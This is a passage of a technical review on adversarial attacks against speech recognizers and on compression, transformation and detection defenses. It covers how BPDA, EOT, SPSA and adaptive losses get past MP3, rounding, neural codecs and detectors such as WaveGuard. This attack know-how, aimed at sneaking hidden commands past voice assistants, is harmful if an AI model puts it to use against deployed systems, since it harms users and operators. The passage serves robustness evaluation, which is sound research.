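Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative, such as a quantizer. Their remedy is BPDA, which runs the real transformation forwards and differentiates a smooth stand-in S, with S(x) ≈ C(x), on the way back:

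∇L(f(C(x))) ≈ J_S(x)ᵀ · g

The simplest stand-in is the identity, S(x) = x. Its matrix of derivatives is the identity matrix, so the formula reduces to g. The attacker compresses the recording, computes the recognizer's gradient at the compressed version, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed recording. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient would. Athalye and colleagues also found that the stand-in usually works better when used only on the backward pass. When they used it on the forward pass too, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another.

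Stochastic gradients come from defenses that change at random on every run. A gradient from one run points the wrong way for the next. EOT averages over the distribution T from which the defense draws its transformations t:

∇E[L(f(t(x)))] = E[∇L(f(t(x)))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)))

The sum runs over k random draws. Ten draws gave useful gradients against a defense that randomly switched off neurons.

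Defenses that run a network many times in a row can make gradients vanish or explode, because the gradient is a product of many factors. If each of fifty passes halves it, less than a quadrillionth remains. Attackers avoid this with a change of variable, called reparameterization. They find a differentiable function h whose outputs the defense C leaves unchanged, so that C(h(z)) = h(z), and search over z instead of x. The gradient then only has to pass through f(h(z)), where f is the model under attack.

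Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defense | Cause | Attack that worked | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, including JPEG | shattered, stochastic | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
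| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | high-confidence examples that ignore the detector | 5% |
| Random pruning of neurons | stochastic | averaged gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the defenses. Athalye and colleagues count the first six as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the attacks could not reduce accuracy below the level their proposers had claimed.

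Of these defenses, input transformations are the most similar to audio compression. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested JPEG, coarser pixel values and several more elaborate methods. The best method kept accuracy above 60% in their tests, and they attributed the strength of the top two to randomness and the lack of a derivative. Athalye and colleagues beat JPEG and the coarser pixel values with the identity gradient alone, and they needed to add EOT only for the random methods.

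### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the attack is failing because of its gradients.

- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones. An iterative attack has every advantage over a one-step attack, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access. The second attacker knows everything the first knows, and could run the same attack.
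- Success stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, the attacker can replace the input entirely. For speech, that means swapping the recording for silence or for another sentence.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more success. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

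These signs may not catch every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends checking individual inputs too, because an average can hide inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a large gap in accuracy between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks, because a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack improves.

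The second sign is harder to interpret for speech because, as Abdullah and colleagues found, perturbations almost never transfer between recognizers. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a speech defense is masking gradients. A better check is to compare the adaptive attack with a non-adaptive one. If the adaptive attack does less damage, its search has failed, because the attacker could have submitted the non-adaptive perturbation instead. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each input, which rules out this error.

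Sometimes the model itself is harder to attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense that randomly masks an image and then reconstructs it. BPDA combined with EOT reduced accuracy only to 15%. When the researchers attacked the classifier without the preprocessing, they found that it had become somewhat robust, apparently from training on masked and reconstructed images. Testing the model alone takes little extra work, and it matters for speech because undefended recognizers can differ in robustness as much as Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 do.

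### When the identity gradient is a good guess

The identity gradient assumes that C(x) ≈ x. Suppose the output of C never differs from its input by more than η at any sample. If the attacker changes the input by d, the output changes by between d − 2η and d + 2η, so treating the slope as 1 is nearly right when d is much larger than η. For smaller changes, the bound doesn't guarantee that this approximation is accurate.

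Rounding to multiples of 256 has η = 128, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of 50. The identity gradient still works because rounding to evenly spaced levels preserves the average change. Its slope of 1 is therefore correct on average, though wrong for nearly every sample. It is most misleading in quiet passages, where everything rounds to zero, but this doesn't hurt the attack. Each sample has its own limit, so a useless change to one doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

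MP3 is also designed to stay close to the waveform, at least where it has enough bits. The averaging argument carries over to the frequency coefficients that the encoder keeps, but the identity gradient also wastes perturbation on those that the encoder rounds to zero. This leaves less for the other frequencies, because all frequencies share the perturbation budget of each sample. MP3 software also delays the audio, typically by around a thousand samples, so the attacker has to undo the delay to apply the gradient to the right samples.

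*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which works on images, treats only the rounding step as the identity in the backward pass. Doing the same here changes little, because the frequency transform before the rounding and the inverse transform after it cancel, leaving the backward pass close to the identity. A smooth approximation of rounding like Shin and Song's cubic does better in principle, because its slope is near zero for coefficients well inside the range that rounds to zero.

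Copying the gradient from a codec's output to its input assumes that the two waveforms nearly match. A neural codec can break this assumption. Mimi, trained without a waveform penalty, can produce output that sounds right while its samples differ from the input. If a codec reproduces a 1 kHz tone half a millisecond late, the delay is eight samples at 16 kHz, or half a cycle, so the rebuilt tone rises wherever the original falls. If more energy at 1 kHz would confuse the recognizer, the gradient at the rebuilt audio has the same shape as the rebuilt tone. Adding that gradient to the original audio cancels part of the original tone, which reduces the energy the attacker wanted to increase.

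Real codecs aren't necessarily this bad at every frequency, and EnCodec's training penalizes waveform differences. But the results of Prescott and colleagues fit the pattern. Their identity-gradient attack did heavy damage to Whisper through MP3 but little through EnCodec, DAC or Mimi.

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) proposes transformations designed to break the assumption behind the identity gradient. Each is meant to leave the classifier's answer unchanged, move the image far from the original, give a different output each time, and have no derivative. These transformations held targeted attack success below 7% after 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT. That is strong evidence that they resist attacks using the identity gradient, but much weaker evidence that they resist other attacks, because they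 were designed to defeat that one approximation. A neural codec with a randomly chosen RVQ depth has roughly the same four properties, although they were not chosen for this purpose.

### Better stand-ins

A codec's encoder E and decoder G are differentiable, but the quantizer between them is not. An attacker can therefore differentiate E and G exactly and use the identity as the derivative of the quantizer alone. This approximation is much more reasonable for the quantizer than for the whole codec, because RVQ picks codebook entries whose sum lies close to the encoder's output. Codec developers use the same trick in training, and EnCodec's encoder could not have learned from the decoder's errors without it. Prescott and colleagues compared an attack that uses the identity for the whole codec with one that differentiates the encoder and decoder and softens the quantizer. Because the second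 attack changes both the treatment of the encoder and decoder and that of the quantizer, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the softening.

Softening replaces the choice of one codebook entry with a weighted average of all of them. For an input r and entries eⱼ, the weights are

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖²/τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖²/τ)

and the output is Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ. The temperature τ sets how blurred the choice is. With the codebook {−1, 0, 1} and τ = 1, the slope is 0.83 at r = 0.20 and 0.74 at r = 0.48, which is not far from the identity. At τ = 0.1 the slope falls to 0.05 at 0.20 and rises to 4.8 at 0.48, just below the boundary at 0.5. The gradient now points to the inputs where a small push will change the code. If τ shrinks much further, the slopes away from the boundary vanish and the original problem returns.

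τ is difficult to choose because it has to match the scale of the codec's vectors. Roh and colleagues give typical latent magnitudes of about 50 for EnCodec and 0.05 for Mimi. If codebook distances scale the same way, squared distances differ by a factor of about a million, so a temperature that gives Mimi's codebook entries nearly equal weight would leave EnCodec's selection almost one-hot. Prescott and colleagues lowered τ from about 1.0 to 0.1 for every codec. They acknowledge that the effective sharpness varies and that their results are not worst-case estimates.

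An attacker can also train a network to imitate the transformation and use that network's gradients, but this can work less well than treating the transformation as the identity when computing gradients. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked an image defense that applies a random series of transformations, some of them without derivatives. The attack reduced accuracy from 88.10% to 52.32% when it used trained imitations for most of the transformations, and to 36.49% when it used the identity for all of them. Using exact gradients wherever they existed and trained imitations for the rest reduced accuracy to 25.24%.

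They suggest several reasons why the trained networks performed poorly. The networks were small, and each output pixel could depend only on nearby input pixels, so they could not imitate a crop that moves pixels far. The networks had also been trained on clean images but had to handle partly transformed ones during the attack. When transformations are chained, one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

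Even exact gradients don't guarantee a strong attack. On a version of the defense that used only differentiable transformations, the standard EOT attack left accuracy at 70.79%, while an attack with a better loss and optimizer reduced it to 6.34%.

An attacker's approximation errors can also build up when the defense repeats the step being approximated. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) defended a classifier with an iterative transformation and found that BPDA beat it at up to two iterations but hardly ever at more than four. They were testing their own defense, so a more determined attacker might have done better. Still, a softened attack on RVQ at full depth must approximate up to 32 stages in sequence, each quantizing the residual left by the one before.

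### Attacks without gradients

Some attacks never differentiate the defense. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) draws a random vector v of +1s and −1s, evaluates the loss on either side of the current input, and estimates the gradient as

(L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / (2h) · v

where h is a small step. The attacker averages this over many draws of v and then proceeds as in PGD. The formula needs only the loss, so a quantizer is no obstacle as long as h is large enough to cross some boundaries. Xiao and Zheng saw what happens otherwise when they estimated derivatives of their own transformation this way, one pixel at a time. For h below about 0.00001 the estimates vanished, and for larger values they swung wildly.

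SPSA needs many queries on audio because the inputs are large. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 values, while ten seconds of speech at 16 kHz has 160,000, and each pair of evaluations yields a single number about all of them. If SPSA fails against a codec, the attacker may just have run out of queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also warns that some defenses can fool gradient-free attacks, just as others fool gradient-based ones.

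Reparameterization offers an attacker who has the codec a way around the quantizer. The attacker searches over the codec's latent vectors z and submits the decoded audio G(z), expecting the codec to leave its own output largely unchanged on a second pass. Roh and colleagues search a codec's latent space in this way. The method can fail if the second pass changes the audio, as a similar attack on Defense-GAN showed. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce, and Athalye and colleagues easily found adversarial images among the generator's outputs. But the defense only approximates the closest image, and its errors changed those adversarial images enough to make them harmless. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

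## Tests in which the attacker ignores the compression

Several early tests of audio compression as a defense used non-adaptive attacks, so the attackers didn't have to compute gradients through a quantizer. Such tests measure how well a perturbation survives a change the attacker didn't plan for.

### The attacker's phrase disappears

ADAGIO, from 2018, is a demonstration tool that lets a user upload a recording, attack it, and then compress it with MP3 or AMR to see whether the correct transcript comes back. Das and colleagues tested these defenses on the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to aim each recording at five phrases drawn at random from the same collection, which gave them 500 adversarial examples against DeepSpeech. Without compression, 92.45% of the examples produced exactly the attacker's phrase, and after MP3 or AMR compression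 none did. No whole number out of 500 gives 92.45%, so that figure must come from a different count or be some kind of average.

A defense can more easily cut the attack's success rate to zero when success requires an exact match with the target phrase. Suppose the phrase has 30 characters, and each survives compression with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The whole phrase then survives only about 4% of the time. The adversarial examples are also fragile because the attack looks for the quietest perturbation that still works.

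Das and colleagues assumed a non-adaptive attacker because an adaptive version of the attack was "prohibitively slow and often does not converge". But *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper that supplied their attack, reports that the ordinary version takes about an hour on one graphics card, for up to 5,000 steps. An attack with the identity gradient adds one round of compression to each step, which is about eight extra minutes if a round takes a tenth of a second. Carlini and Wagner had already used this method to make examples that survived MP3, with about 15 dB more distortion. Speed is therefore a weak reason for leaving out the adaptive test, at least for MP3. Failure to converge may be a real obstacle for AMR, which follows the waveform less closely.

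Later in 2018, the same group gave another explanation of why compression works. *Compression to the Rescue* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues) argues that most attacks need the model's gradient, and that compression "denies a useful gradient to the attacker" because it usually has no derivative. This describes obfuscated gradients, presented as an advantage. The ADAGIO experiment can't support this explanation because its attacker had DeepSpeech's full gradient and never tried to differentiate the codec. MP3 and AMR worked in that experiment because the adversarial examples were fragile.

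### The errors that remain

Das and colleagues also measured word error rates, and these look much less like a complete defense.

| Audio | No compression | AMR | MP3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 36.9% | 48.8% | 40.0% |
| Attacked | 128.7% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| Increase from the attack, in points | 91.8 | 17.8 | 38.0 |

After MP3, the attack still adds 38 points to the error rate, about two fifths of what it added without compression. AMR cuts the increase to about a fifth, but it also raises the error rate on clean speech by 11.9 points, compared with 3.1 for MP3. That loss of accuracy would affect every recording, attacked or not. Under either codec, the attacker fails to make an assistant carry out a specific command but can still often make it misunderstand its user.

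The source of the remaining errors is unclear because Das and colleagues did not report the loudness of their perturbations or the codecs' bitrates, and did not test random noise of the same size. Some of these errors may come simply from the amount of noise left in the recording.

Andronic and colleagues tried to cause errors of this kind directly, with an untargeted attack on four recognizers. All four have the same architecture and were trained on the same English speech, about 130 hours in total. One was trained on uncompressed audio and the other three on MP3 versions at 128, 64 and 24 kbps.

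Andronic and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign, whereas PGD takes many small ones. They applied it to the features that the recognizer computes from the waveform, log energies in a set of frequency bands. These features contain no phase information, so the researchers had to reconstruct a waveform from them, which introduced audible artifacts. They then compressed the reconstructed audio to MP3 at 24 kbps. The table gives the character error rate at each stage.

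| Recognizer trained on | Clean audio | Altered features | Reconstructed audio | Reconstructed audio after MP3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncompressed audio | 17.8% | 70.5% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 18.8% | 72.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 18.6% | 71.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 20.2% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 55.3% |

Andronic and colleagues report that the error rate was 19% to 21% lower on the compressed audio than on the altered features. Most of this drop came from reconstructing the waveform, which they did only to get audio they could compress. Reconstruction lowered the error rate by 8.3 to 8.7 points, and MP3 lowered it by another 4.8 to 6.6. After both steps, the error rate was still 38 points above the clean rate on average.

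Training on compressed speech barely helped. The recognizer trained on 24 kbps MP3 had an error rate of 69.0% on altered features, compared with 70.5% for the one trained on uncompressed audio.

The single-step attack was also weak. Carlini and Wagner tried such attacks on DeepSpeech and found that the loss soon stopped falling. Single steps could not produce a chosen phrase. They could cause errors, but iterative attacks did so with less distortion. MP3 recovered only a small part of the transcript even though the attack did not account for MP3 and used its distortion budget poorly.

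### Whether MP3 singles out adversarial noise

Andronic and colleagues claim in the abstract of the conference version that MP3 diminishes adversarial noise "exclusively". Their evidence is the control with ordinary noise, in which MP3 raised the error rate every time.

Compression itself causes part of that rise. Comparing recordings that start with similar error rates is also fairer, since a recognizer that already gets most characters wrong has less room to get worse. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 dB, MP3 raises the error rate from 66.2% to 78.7% for white noise and from 67.4% to 79.8% for pink noise. For the adversarial audio, it lowers the rate from 62.2% to 57.4%. The control therefore supports the conclusion that MP3 affects adversarial noise differently from white and pink noise.

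MP3 could remove the same share of adversarial and ordinary noise and still reduce errors only on the adversarial audio, so such a reduction doesn't show that MP3 removes adversarial noise selectively. An adversarial perturbation causes errors because of its direction, so anything that disturbs the direction weakens it, while ordinary noise has no harmful direction to disturb.

To tell these explanations apart, one has to disturb adversarial audio in some other way and see whether it recovers too. Carlini and Wagner did this with faint random noise, which broke their examples. In a similar test within the pipeline of Andronic and colleagues, reconstructing the waveform raised the error rate on clean speech by only 1.3 points and reduced errors on adversarial audio more than MP3 did. MP3's apparent selectivity is therefore probably due to the fragility of the perturbation. In her thesis on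 the same experiments, *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise*, Andronic (2020) also found that errors fell further when the compressed examples came from a different audio format than the recognizer's training data, as one would expect if the perturbation were tuned to one set of conditions.

The estimated signal-to-noise ratios rose after compression, which is better evidence that MP3 removes something. But the character error rate fell by only about 5 points. Either MP3 mostly removed noise that had little effect on the recognizer, or the damage from compression cancelled much of the benefit.

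The evidence that MP3 raised the signal-to-noise ratio is in the histograms of these estimates. The statistical test that Andronic and colleagues ran adds little. They applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, to the counts in the histograms' 50 bins and got p = 0.039. The counts give the heights of the bars but not their positions. If MP3 had raised every ratio by exactly 10 dB, the bars would have moved to the right without changing height, and the test would have found no difference.

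### Codecs as detectors

If compression reliably breaks adversarial examples, an operator can use it to detect them. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compared a model's answers to a recording before and after compression and flagged the recording if they differed. Detection doesn't recover the original speech, so the operator can only reject the recording or ask the speaker to repeat it.

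They attacked a small network that recognizes single spoken words, a much easier task than transcribing sentences. For each of the 90 ways to turn one of ten words into another, they made 20 adversarial examples, 1,800 in all, using a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues that needs no gradients. They tested the detectors on these and on 1,800 clean clips. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial clips that the detector flags. Because the two groups are the same size, the false alarm rate on clean clips can be calculated from the other columns as recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

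| Transformation | Precision | Recall | False alarms on clean clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP3 | 93.7% | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Speex | 93.7% | 88.5% | 5.9% |
| Panning and lengthening by 1% | 95.8% | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |

Speex, an older speech codec that models the vocal tract much as AMR does, detected the most adversarial clips. Flagging a clip when at least two of the six transformations changed the answer gave 91.2% recall and 93.5% precision, only slightly better than Speex alone.

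The high precision depends on half of the test clips being adversarial. If one clip in a thousand were adversarial, Speex would raise about 67 false alarms for every adversarial clip it detected, and its precision would be about 1.5%. A voice assistant that rejected 6% of ordinary commands would also annoy its users.

Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the model had correctly classified only 40.4% of the clean clips their combined detector flagged, compared with 92.7% of the clean clips that passed. The detector therefore seems to pick out recordings on which the model's answer is unstable, whatever the cause. Adversarial examples are also unstable if the attack stops soon after it succeeds. An attacker who kept going until the model was confident in the wrong word might get past the detector without knowing which codecs it uses.

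Random noise detects adversarial audio about as well as the best codec. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) added increasing amounts of noise to each clip until the model's answer changed, and flagged the clips that needed little. The method's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.914, against 0.910 for Speex. The comparison may favor noise a little, because Rajaratnam and Kalita left out 128 of their 1,800 examples that didn't fool the model, while the earlier test counted all 1,800. An example that never fooled the model is hard to tell from a clean clip. Still, a detector with no model of hearing matched one built on a speech codec, which is more evidence that these tests mainly measure how fragile the adversarial examples are.

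Examples that escaped the combined detector had an average frequency 988 Hz above that of the clean recording, compared with 1,176 Hz for those it caught. Rajaratnam and colleagues infer that an attacker could evade detection by concentrating the perturbation in the frequency range of speech. They combined several transformations partly because an attacker can adapt to any single one, but they warn that adaptive attacks on image classifiers had already beaten combinations of weak defenses. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) later applied the same before-and-after comparison to speech recognizers.

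### Which attackers these tests cover

A non-adaptive test is a fair model of some real attackers, such as one who replays an adversarial file that somebody else published, or one who computes a perturbation against a freely available recognizer and uploads it to a service without knowing that the service compresses its audio. The ADAGIO result is good evidence that these attackers won't get a hidden command through word for word, which matters most for a system that acts only on exact commands. The protection lasts only until the attacker suspects a codec, for example after repeated failed uploads.

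Attacks that ignore the codec can also differ in how well they survive it. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works, which leaves little margin for later changes to the file. PGD with a fixed budget keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps, so its perturbations can have more margin. A codec that stops the first kind of example may therefore not stop the second.

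The ranking of transformations also changes with the attack and the measure. Rajaratnam and colleagues cite a student project in which a low-pass filter recovered the original transcript for 90.11% of Carlini and Wagner's examples but noticeably reduced accuracy on clean speech. In their own test, a band-pass filter, which also removes high frequencies, had the lowest recall of the six transformations. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who recovered the original word in 63.8% of examples from the genetic attack by rounding samples to multiples of 256. *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-aided Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2019) also proposed compression against targeted attacks. Success rates from studies like these, or from non-adaptive tests of neural codecs, can't show which codec would hold up best against an informed attacker.

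A non-adaptive test is more informative when the defense fails than when it succeeds, because an informed attacker can always use the non-adaptive file. An informed attacker could therefore cause a word error rate of at least 78.0% after MP3 in ADAGIO's setup, and a character error rate of at least 57.4% in the recognizer trained on uncompressed audio. The attack success rate of zero does not rule out success by an informed attacker.

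## Adaptive attacks on compression defenses for speech and speaker recognition

Carlini and Wagner had bypassed MP3 compression before Das and colleagues proposed it as a defense for speech. The first version of *Audio Adversarial Examples*, from January 2018, reports that examples built to withstand random noise also survived MP3 "without any modifications". Making them withstand the noise had required about 10 dB of extra distortion. In a revised version from March 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked MP3 directly, treating its gradient as the identity, and got examples that survived it with about 15 dB more distortion. Das and colleagues cited the paper when they published ADAGIO in May 2018, but they tested MP3 only against an attacker who did not account for it.

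A 15 dB increase multiplies the perturbation's peak amplitude by about 5.6. From Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB, that would raise it from about 3% of the speech's peak to about 16%. Neither version gives the MP3 bitrate, the number of recordings or the success rate, so the result shows that MP3-resistant examples exist but not how reliably an attacker can make them.

Later studies attacked other transformations, and their results differ mainly in how loud the attacker had to make the perturbation. Some defenses fail against an adaptive attack that is barely louder than the ordinary one. Others fail only against a much louder perturbation, which a listener may notice. A few hold within the tested budget, but it is unclear whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

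### Rounding, smoothing and downsampling

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tested simple transformations of DeepSpeech's input with and without an adaptive attacker. They attacked 50 recordings each from LibriSpeech and Common Voice with Carlini and Wagner's method. The transformations rounded samples to multiples of 256, downsampled from 16 to 8 kHz and back, or replaced each sample with the mean or median of a seven-sample window.

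An attacker who ignored the defense did badly on some of these tests. Rounding removed 72% of the errors on attacked LibriSpeech recordings. On Common Voice it removed only about a quarter, and it raised the error rate on clean speech by 56%. In an easier test, on a network that recognizes single words, each of the transformations cut an attack's success rate from 84% to 2–3%.

Yang and colleagues also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses short frames of speech into a small vector and rebuilds them, much like a neural codec without the quantizer. It failed even without an adaptive attack. On Common Voice, it raised the word error rate on clean speech from 27.5% to 57.6%, and the error rate on attacked speech was still 76.5%.

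The adaptive tests used a separate attack for each transformation. The attack on downsampling perturbed only the samples that downsampling keeps. Average smoothing has an exact gradient, while for median smoothing the attack passed the gradient back to the sample that supplied the median. The attack on rounding made the perturbation a multiple of 256, because adding 256 to a sample moves its rounded value by exactly 256.

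Each cell in the table gives the LibriSpeech result, then the Common Voice result. "Errors left" is the error rate on attacked speech after the transformation, as a share of the rate before it, when the attacker ignores the defense. The last column gives the loudness of the adaptive perturbation relative to the speech, except in the top row, where the perturbation is from the ordinary attack.

| Transformation | Errors left | Adaptive attack success rate | Perturbation loudness |
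| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% / 100% | – | −36.1 / −35.7 dB |
| Average smoothing | – | – | −25.6 / −25.1 dB |
| Median smoothing | 34% / 77% | 98% / 96% | −23.6 / −23.4 dB |
| Downsampling | 40% / 73% | 92% / 90% | −21.4 / −20.9 dB |
| Rounding | 28% / 74% | 98% / 100% | −11.0 / −9.5 dB |

Smoothing and downsampling forced the attacker to make the perturbation 10 to 15 dB louder, and rounding forced an increase of 25 to 26 dB. With rounding, the perturbation was at −9.5 dB, so its peak was a third of the speech's peak. That is louder than the −15 to −45 dB range that Yang and colleagues cite as tolerable. Their measurements therefore don't support their description of the increase as small enough for human ears to ignore.

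That much distortion was probably due to the attack's design rather than to rounding. The attack changed samples only by multiples of 256, so every change was at least 256. An attack that slightly shifts samples already near a rounding boundary should get the same effect with much less distortion, and a later study found an attack on coarser rounding that needed far less.

### Detectors that compare two transcripts

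Yang and colleagues concluded that transformations were not worth pursuing and proposed a detector instead. Their temporal-dependency check transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, and compares that transcript with the same part of the full transcript. The two mostly agree for clean speech. One clean recording was transcribed in full as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". An adversarial recording that DeepSpeech transcribed as "hey google" gave "he is" for its first half.

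The detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the first half of the recording and measuring disagreement by word error rate, the detector had an AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice.

They then tried three adaptive attacks. Perturbing only the first part of the recording succeeded 2% of the time. Attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed, because the joined recording no longer produced the target phrase. The most successful attack added a second term to the attacker's loss, so that the whole recording would produce the target phrase and its first half would produce the matching part of the phrase. This reduced the AUC to 0.607 when the defender also used the first half. The AUC was 0.957 when the defender used the first two thirds, and 0.889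 when the defender drew the fraction at random between 0.2 and 0.8.

Yang and colleagues took this as evidence that random fractions resist adaptive attacks. But in their own results, the AUC against the random defender fell from 0.889 to 0.785 when the attacker covered three fractions instead of one, so the attack was still improving. According to Hussain and colleagues, a later attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) included several fractions in its loss and fooled the detector every time with very little added perturbation.

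WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares transcripts before and after a transformation g. It flags a recording x if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where C is the recognizer, t is a threshold, and CER is the number of character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. They set t from 50 clean and 50 adversarial recordings for each attack. For DeepSpeech, t ranged from 0.32 for filtering to 0.48 for downsampling. An attacker therefore doesn't need the two transcripts to match exactly. With downsampling, nearly half the characters can differ.

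They tested five transformations on 100 Common Voice recordings: downsampling to 6 kHz, rounding to 6 bits, a filter that weakens very low and high frequencies, and two methods that rebuild the speech from a coarse description. Two attacks targeted DeepSpeech. One was Carlini and Wagner's, and the other was an untargeted attack that adds one universal perturbation to every recording. Two more attacks, from *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), targeted Google's Lingvo recognizer. One hides the perturbation under louder sounds (masking), and the other trains it to survive simulated room acoustics.

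None of these attackers knew about the detector. Its accuracy was at least 95% against all three targeted attacks, whichever transformation it used, and 83% to 92% against the untargeted universal perturbation. Untargeted attacks are harder to detect this way because they corrupt the original transcript rather than replace it with a different phrase, so the transcript changes less when the transformation disrupts the perturbation.

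The transformations also recovered the original words best for the attack that relied on masking, which fits the argument that perceptual compression discards what listeners can't hear. But that attack looks for a perturbation people can't notice, so its examples may just have little margin.

### What it costs to fool WaveGuard

An adaptive attacker has to make both the original recording and its transformed copy produce the target phrase τ. Hussain and colleagues added the two losses,

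ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

and minimized the sum for 5,000 steps against DeepSpeech. They started with a cap of 500 on the 16-bit scale, where full amplitude is 32,768. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the cap by a fifth and continued. They always ran the real transformation forwards. For rounding and filtering, they used the identity gradient. For downsampling the identity gradient worked only with high distortion, so they wrote a differentiable version for the backward pass.

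| Transformation | Starting cap | Average peak of δ | Loudness | Transformed copy gives the phrase | AUC of the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
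| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC inversion | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to score the adversarial recordings as less suspicious than the clean ones. This happened because the attack had optimized its recordings to survive the transformation, while the clean speech had not been optimized at all.

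Filtering barely hindered the attacker. Downsampling required a perturbation about four times as large as the one needed against DeepSpeech alone, but at −32.7 dB it was still a little quieter than the average in Carlini and Wagner's first experiments.

Rounding to 6 bits increased the perturbation the attacker needed by 8.6 dB, much less than the 25 dB increase in Yang and colleagues' attack, although the rounding was coarser. Its 64 evenly spaced levels are 1,024 apart, four times Yang and colleagues' step of 256. The perturbation's average peak was only 215, but if samples are spread evenly, about 42% lie within 215 of a rounding boundary, so small changes can alter many rounded values. The identity gradient was enough to find such changes. The studies differ in other ways, including the strength of the undefended attack, but the gap supports the view that Yang and colleagues' attack used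 a larger perturbation than necessary.

WaveGuard's numbers also overstate how loud a perturbation an attacker would need if an operator used rounding or downsampling to clean the audio instead of to detect attacks. The recognizer would transcribe only the cleaned recording, so the attacker would have to satisfy only the second loss. Any perturbation that beats the detector with the exact target phrase also beats the cleaning step, so the quietest attack on the cleaning step can't be louder than the quietest such attack on the detector.

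### Rebuilding speech from a coarse description

Mel and LPC inversion rebuild the waveform from a short description of the speech, so they are the transformations in WaveGuard that most resemble a neural codec. Mel inversion reduces the audio to energies in 80 frequency bands, discards the phase (where each wave is in its cycle), and estimates a waveform that would have those energies. LPC inversion fits a filter with 20 coefficients to every 25 milliseconds of speech (AMR uses ten coefficients), then drives the filter with random noise, so the result keeps the shape of the vocal tract but loses the voice's pitch.

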